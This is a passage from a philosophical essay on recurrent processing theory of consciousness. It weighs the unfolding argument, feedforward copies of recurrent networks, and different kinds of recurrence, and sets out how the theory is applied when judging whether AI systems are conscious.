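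The real difficulty is step 1, because RPT's supporters could mean several things by it.

### Which claims the argument reaches

If step 1 means that no feedforward system could group, it is false, and one counterexample is enough to show it. This only slightly weakens Lamme's position, because the claim comes mainly from vision modellers.

If step 1 is about the primate brain, results from artificial networks can't refute it. They do remove one argument for it, that the brain must use recurrence because people trace curves and tracing requires recurrence. Without that second premise, support for step 1 has to come from evidence about the brain itself.

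Recurrent processing theory claims that conscious seeing is recurrent processing, which implies nothing about what unconscious systems can do. The theory already allows an unconscious feedforward sweep to recognise a face, and it can just as easily allow an unconscious network to group dashes. ResNet-50 would contradict the theory only if it consciously saw the paths, and its answers on Pathfinder are no evidence that it does.

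The argument does show that we cannot infer from a system's grouping that it is recurrent. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feedforward chain designed to respond to inputs in exactly the same way after a chosen delay. However often an experimenter sets the input and reads the output at that delay, the results give no evidence about which network is which. Recording a single interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 for identifying them after about 17 trials. Finding out whether a system that groups is recurrent therefore requires looking inside it.

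### What is left for grouping to explain

The argument weakens RPT's explanation of conscious seeing more than it weakens the theory itself. The unrolled copy of the looped tracer does the same grouping without recurrence, so a defender of RPT has to decide whether grouping or recurrence matters for seeing a unified scene.

If grouping is what matters for conscious seeing, the looped tracer and its feedforward copy are equally good candidates for it, and recurrence is only the brain's way of grouping. RPT would then be a theory of perceptual organisation.

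If recurrence matters, the theory needs some other reason why. It also needs a lower limit on which loops count, since even two units that excite each other form a loop. Doerig and colleagues later turned this problem into a test for theories of consciousness. According to *Consciousness: Matter or EMF?*, many theories imply that networks of fewer than ten neurons are conscious, and adding a minimum size or complexity is arbitrary unless the theory predicts it. Requiring grouping would have been a well-motivated limit, since a two-unit loop doesn't organise a scene. A defender can still require both recurrence and grouping, but then has to explain why grouping counts only when a loop does it.

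Defenders can reply that seeing could be identical to recurrence even if other processes can also group. Water is H2O, and finding another liquid that puts out fires wouldn't change that. This is a good answer to the charge that feedforward grouping contradicts RPT. But chemists accepted that water is H2O because its composition explains how it freezes, boils and reacts. An identity between seeing and recurrence needs similar support, and the unity of the scene was one of the best candidates for providing it.

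Defenders of the theory can also say that recurrence explains grouping in brains even if other systems group differently, just as wings explain how birds fly even though balloons fly without them. This defends the neuroscience but not the identity claim, since nobody would conclude from studying birds that flying is the same thing as flapping.

A more promising reply is that feedforward networks do the wrong kind of grouping. ResNet-50 answers yes or no from a feature map too coarse to keep every dash separate. In the visual cortex, the neurons that represent each piece of the curve fire faster, so the detail of the scene and its organisation are present together. This distinguishes the brain from ResNet-50, but it doesn't distinguish the looped tracer from its copy, because the copy's last layer holds the same detailed map as the looped tracer's last round. The remaining difference is that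 the looped tracer updates one set of units, while the copy writes each new version of the map into new units. Perhaps reusing the same units matters for experience, but showing that would take an argument that doesn't rest on grouping.

### The unfolding argument

The unrolled copy also raises a problem about evidence. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, contend that no experiment can support a theory that identifies consciousness with a causal structure, meaning a pattern of influence between a system's parts. Their main targets are RPT and integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a measure called φ that is always zero in a feedforward system. An earlier conference paper by Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018) had the subtitle *Why Recurrent Processing Cannot Explain Consciousness*. The 2019 version has four premises:

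1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field means measurements based on people's reports of what they experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to find.

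RPT is then false if the feedforward system can be conscious. If it can't, RPT can't be tested scientifically, because no permitted evidence could show that the two systems differ in consciousness.

Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon replacing the sound-processing areas of someone's brain with a feedforward implant. The implant turns the same incoming spikes into the same outgoing spikes, so the rest of the brain works as before and the person still reports hearing the rain. In a visual version, the person's curve-tracing circuit would be the looped tracer. The surgeon would replace it with the unrolled copy, and the person would still say they saw the curve. Stimulating the brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses wouldn't reveal the difference, because Doerig and colleagues count such interventions as further inputs, which a suitable feedforward system could handle in the same way.

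They accept that recurrence may be a good sign of consciousness in people. They explain this by pointing out that a brain has to fit inside a skull, and recurrent circuits often need far fewer neurons than feedforward ones. Recurrence would then accompany consciousness without being identical to it. This account fits the monkey recordings as well as Lamme's does, without assuming a special link between recurrence and experience.

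Doerig also led the 2020 study arguing that feedforward convolutional networks can't show uncrowding. Unrolling a capsule network that uncrowds would give a feedforward network that uncrowds too, so the two positions are compatible only if the 2020 claim is limited to networks that pool information over wider and wider areas, as standard ones do.

The unfolding argument requires only that a feedforward equivalent of a recurrent network be possible, so training a feedforward network that succeeds on Pathfinder adds almost nothing to the argument. For the same reason, recurrent processing theory would still face the argument if every trained feedforward network had failed.

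### Where the copy stops matching

One reply is that the two systems are not fully equivalent, since the unrolled copy matches the looped tracer for only eight rounds. He and colleagues prove that a feedforward network can match a recurrent one for any length of time an experimenter chooses, but the experimenter has to choose a finite length. *Time consciousness* (2021) makes a related objection, that the argument treats perception as an input at one moment and an output at a later one. That description fits the tracers, which start afresh with each image, but not the visual cortex, which never starts afresh.

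The looped tracer and its unrolled copy also respond differently to damage. Cutting one connection in the looped tracer removes it from all eight rounds, but cutting one in the copy affects only one layer. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* (2022) points out that unrolled systems tend to diverge from their originals after such interventions, and suggests that unrolling a human brain for even a few hundred milliseconds might take "supra-astronomical" resources. That estimate looks exaggerated if unrolling means one copy of the brain per time step. With one-millisecond steps, 300 milliseconds would take 300 copies, which is far too many to fit in a skull but not an astronomical number.

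Learning is a third difference. If the looped tracer changes its weights after every image, a copy with fixed weights soon stops matching it. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) argues that this is why theories based on continual learning can escape the unfolding argument and similar arguments. Hoel also concludes that deployed language models aren't conscious, since they don't keep learning. This reply might appeal to Lamme, whose 2006 account emphasized learning more than grouping.

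However, an engineer can repair each mismatch by adding layers, cutting the same connection in all eight layers or making the same weight change in all eight. A copy that learned this way would still process each image without a loop. Its only loop would be a slow one, in which past activity changes the weights that shape later activity. A defender of RPT therefore can't use continual learning to separate recurrent systems from feedforward ones, because both can learn.

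### Testing recurrence in people

Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, defended causal structure theories and called for a science that goes beyond functionalism and behaviourism. Tsuchiya extended the case with Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) in *When philosophical nuance matters*. They reject the premise that reports and other public measurements are the only starting point. They argue that a researcher can infer, without asking, that an attentive person looking at a bright, unmasked picture sees it, because the researcher has a similar brain and would see the picture in that person's place.

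Usher and colleagues also deny that testing recurrence in the brain is circular. Researchers could use magnetic pulses to disrupt recurrent activity in their own visual areas and notice whether their experience changed. They wouldn't have to assume RPT to interpret the result. If their experience stayed the same when recurrence stopped, that would be strong evidence against RPT.

The opposite result would be harder to interpret. A pulse that stops recurrent activity in the visual cortex probably stops grouping as well, so the loss of either could explain the loss of experience. To separate the two explanations, the surgeon would have to restore grouping with a feedforward implant, and then the person's reports would be the same by design. Usher and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection and reply that the experiment can still test whether human consciousness needs recurrence. They add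 that scientists should for now make no claims about systems very different from people, which they call the "humility principle".

The principle is reasonable, but it narrows RPT a good deal. A theory restricted to human brains would not apply to the unrolled copy, ResNet-50 or any other artificial network, so no one could use it to argue that AI systems are unconscious because they are feedforward.

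Herzog and colleagues replied to such critics that first-person experience becomes scientific evidence only once people turn it into public data, such as reports. That seems too strict for ordinary cases, since we can be confident without a report that an alert person with good eyesight sees a bright picture. But the question here is whether the person with the implant is similar to other people, and neither side has a way to settle it.

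### The same answers from a lookup table

Usher and colleagues' other main objection is that the unfolding argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to a lookup table. They borrow the philosopher Ned Block's example of Blockhead, a robot that behaves like a person by looking up every response in an enormous table. The Pathfinder equivalent would be a table with one row for every possible image. Even with only black and white pixels, covering all 150-by-150 images would take 2^22,500 rows, a number with 6,774 digits. The table would give the same answers as the looped tracer without linking one dash to another.

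If researchers could use only inputs and outputs, they couldn't distinguish tracing a path from looking up the answer. Claims about how a system groups, and much of cognitive science, would then be as untestable as claims about consciousness. Doerig and colleagues hold that their argument doesn't apply to functionalist theories, because a feedforward system can carry out the same function. But a lookup table also computes the same input-output function. To exclude it, a functionalist has to consider what happens inside the system, as RPT's supporters want to do.

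Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, put the problem in general terms. A test of a theory uses a set of data, o, in two ways. Researchers infer an experience from it, inf(o), usually on the basis of a report. They also use the theory to derive a set of possible experiences, pred(o), usually from measurements of the system's interior. The theory fails if inf(o) is not in pred(o). Applied to the person with the implant, and on the assumption that this circuit is what matters for seeing the curve, the test gives:

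| Circuit | Report | Inferred experience | Experience predicted by RPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped tracer | "I see the curve" | Sees the curve | Sees the curve |
| Unrolled copy | "I see the curve" | Sees the curve | Doesn't see the curve |

Replacing the circuit changes the prediction but not the inference, so the two must disagree in at least one row. The same kind of substitution works against any theory whose predictions depend on a system's internal workings when researchers base their inferences on its reports. If the theory's predictions also depend on the reports, prediction and inference can never disagree, so the theory is unfalsifiable.

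Kleiner and Hoel think this dilemma affects most current theories, and they attribute it to how the field infers experiences. Ganesh (2020) replied in *C-WARS* that a broad class of functionalist theories avoids it. Hoel has since argued that they don't, because every program has a shortest equivalent that may work quite differently. If Hoel is right, the unfolding argument gives little reason to abandon RPT for a functionalist rival. If Ganesh is right, a version of RPT built around grouping might avoid the dilemma too, but it would have to imply that the unrolled copy is conscious whenever the looped tracer is.

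### Physical, causal and algorithmic recurrence

So far, the looped tracer has counted as recurrent and its copy as feedforward. Whether RPT treats them differently depends on what kind of recurrence the theory requires:

- Algorithmic recurrence: the computation repeatedly applies the same operation to its own result.
- Causal recurrence: the units of the network influence one another in a cycle, whatever hardware runs the network.
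- Physical recurrence: the parts of the machine influence one another in a cycle.

The looped tracer and its copy both have algorithmic recurrence, since they perform the same repeated calculation. On this reading, the copy is not a counterexample to RPT, because the theory implies the same conclusion about both. The unfolding argument would need a different feedforward system, such as the lookup table or a network that reaches the same answers without repeating an operation.

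The feedforward copy lacks causal recurrence, because activity never returns to a unit it has left. On this reading, RPT does treat the copy and the recurrent network differently, and the unfolding argument applies in full.

Whether a network is physically recurrent depends on the machine that runs it. If an engineer gave every unit its own circuit and every connection its own wire, the looped tracer would contain physical loops and the unrolled copy would not. Ordinary AI chips instead load some weights and activity from memory, multiply them, write the result back, and use the same multipliers for the next layer. When such a chip runs the unrolled copy, the output of layer 1 returns to the multipliers as the input to layer 2, just as the output of round 1 returns for round 2 in the looped tracer. The main difference is that the copy's weights may occupy eight places in memory instead of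 one. If a programmer stores the duplicate weights only once, the chip can run both networks with exactly the same steps.

| System | Algorithmic | Causal | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped tracer with a circuit for every unit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unrolled copy with a circuit for every unit | Yes | No | No |
| Looped tracer on an ordinary chip | Yes | Yes | Yes, between multipliers and memory |
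| Unrolled copy on an ordinary chip | Yes | No | Yes, between multipliers and memory |
| ResNet-50 on an ordinary chip | Not shown | No | Yes, between multipliers and memory |

If any physical loop were enough, ResNet-50 and even a spreadsheet would be recurrent whenever they ran on such a chip. A defender of the theory could require the loops to run between parts that represent different pieces of the scene, as they do in the visual cortex. But a multiplier in a chip does calculations for thousands of units in turn, so it doesn't represent any particular piece. On an ordinary chip, both the looped tracer and its copy would therefore fail this stricter standard.

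Supporters of IIT accept a similar result. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, say that a digital computer might in principle do everything a conscious person does but, because of its physical organisation, experience nothing like what a person experiences. RPT's supporters could say the same, but they would then rely on a claim about hardware that the evidence on grouping doesn't support.

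Even in a simple circuit, finding the loops depends on how the circuit is divided into parts. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, designed two controllers for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. Each stores the count in three bits and goes through eight internal states, which correspond to the states of the other. They differ in which bit pattern stands for each count, and this determines whether the bits have to influence one another in a cycle.

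A counter that uses ordinary binary avoids such a cycle. The lowest bit flips with every coin, the middle bit flips when the lowest is 1, and the highest flips when both of the others are 1, so no bit depends on a higher one. If the patterns are assigned at random, lower bits may depend on higher ones too.

Both controllers in the example use three bits, which answers the objection that feedforward equivalents always need more parts. But each bit is stored in a flip-flop, a small circuit that holds its value by feeding its output back into itself. So the controller described as having no feedback lacks it only if each flip-flop counts as a single part. A theory that makes consciousness depend on physical loops would need a rule for what counts as a single part, and Lamme's accounts don't provide one for machines.

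Lamme's 2006 definition fits causal or physical recurrence best, while his 2025 functionalist version is easier to combine with algorithmic recurrence. The 2025 version accommodates the unrolled copy better but loses the sharp distinction between feedforward and recurrent networks.

### How assessments of AI systems use the theory

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, turned several theories into lists of properties to look for in AI systems. They assumed computational functionalism, the view that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. They took two indicators from RPT and kept both in a 2025 follow-up. The indicators are that the parts of the system that process its input use algorithmic recurrence, and that these parts produce organised, integrated perceptual representations.

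In people the two usually go together, if Lamme is right. In artificial networks they come apart in both directions:

| Network | Algorithmic recurrence | Organised perceptual representations |
|---|---|---|
| hGRU trained to highlight the marked path | Yes | Yes, for simple images |
| Its unrolled copy | Yes, if repeating an operation is enough | Yes, for simple images |
| DINOv3 | Not shown | Partly: its features indicate which patches share an object |
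| Convolutional GRU that failed PathTracker | Yes | No evidence |
| ResNet-50 trained on Pathfinder | Not shown | Not shown |

DINOv3 is the most awkward case to score by adding up indicators, because it seems to satisfy much of RPT's second indicator, perceptual organisation, without clearly satisfying the first, recurrence. Giving it half marks would fit neither version of the theory. If recurrence is what makes processing conscious, good grouping shouldn't earn DINOv3 any credit, and if perceptual organisation is what matters, the lack of recurrence shouldn't count against it.

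Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, use probabilities instead of a checklist. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 indicators. The model uses these estimates to update the probability of 20 broader features, and then the probability of consciousness under each of 13 "stances", or views of what consciousness requires. Two of the stances concern recurrent processing, one "pure" and one "perceptual". Shiller and colleagues weighted the stances by how plausible experts find them, and concluded that the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and strongly favoured consciousness in chickens.

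In a model of this kind, grouping could count as evidence of recurrence only while the architecture is unknown. Suppose that 80% of recurrent vision systems and 40% of feedforward ones group well (invented figures). Learning that an unfamiliar system groups well would then double the odds that it is recurrent. But once an engineer has checked the wiring and found no loops, good grouping is no longer evidence of recurrence. It can still raise the probability of consciousness under a stance where perceptual organisation matters in its own right, so good grouping in the same network could reasonably affect that probability differently under the two recurrent-processing stances.

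Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, address the difference between the tracers most directly. They sort theories by the level of description that matters for consciousness in each: behaviour, computation, the causal structure of the physical system, the living organism, or the organism in its environment. They place RPT at the computational level but also describe a causal-structure version, which requires the system's physical parts to constrain one another. A deep feedforward network that mimics a recurrent one doesn't meet that requirement.

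Their account of the computational version is not entirely consistent. When they introduce RPT, they say it predicts that purely feedforward networks will remain unconscious however intelligent they become. Later they say that, on a computational reading, a recurrent system and a deep feedforward network that mimics it should count as equivalent because they implement the same algorithm. These statements can't both be true of the unrolled feedforward copy. The second fits the computational level better, and it would limit the prediction to feedforward networks that don't repeat an operation across their layers.

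At the causal-structure level, their indicator for recurrence requires physical components to influence each other simultaneously, which rules out sequential feedback. The hGRU's rounds happen one after another, so neither it nor its copy would satisfy this indicator when run on an ordinary chip. The visual cortex is a better candidate, since neurons in its lower and higher areas act on one another continuously.

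Chandaria and colleagues apply the same distinction to language models. They regard the models' only loop, from each output back to the next input, as a shallow form of recurrence. But they also cite work by Gurnee and colleagues, who found that language models have a small set of internal representations that many later layers draw on, so successive layers can do some of what repeated steps do in a recurrent network. Chandaria and colleagues take this as evidence about the computational level only. Their illustrative probabilities that current language models are conscious range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they read the evidence and how much credence they give each level. More evidence about the models might narrow that range, but the answer would still depend on the level. Engineers can inspect every weight and step of the looped tracer and its copy, yet what RPT implies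 about the copy still depends on which level the theory is about.
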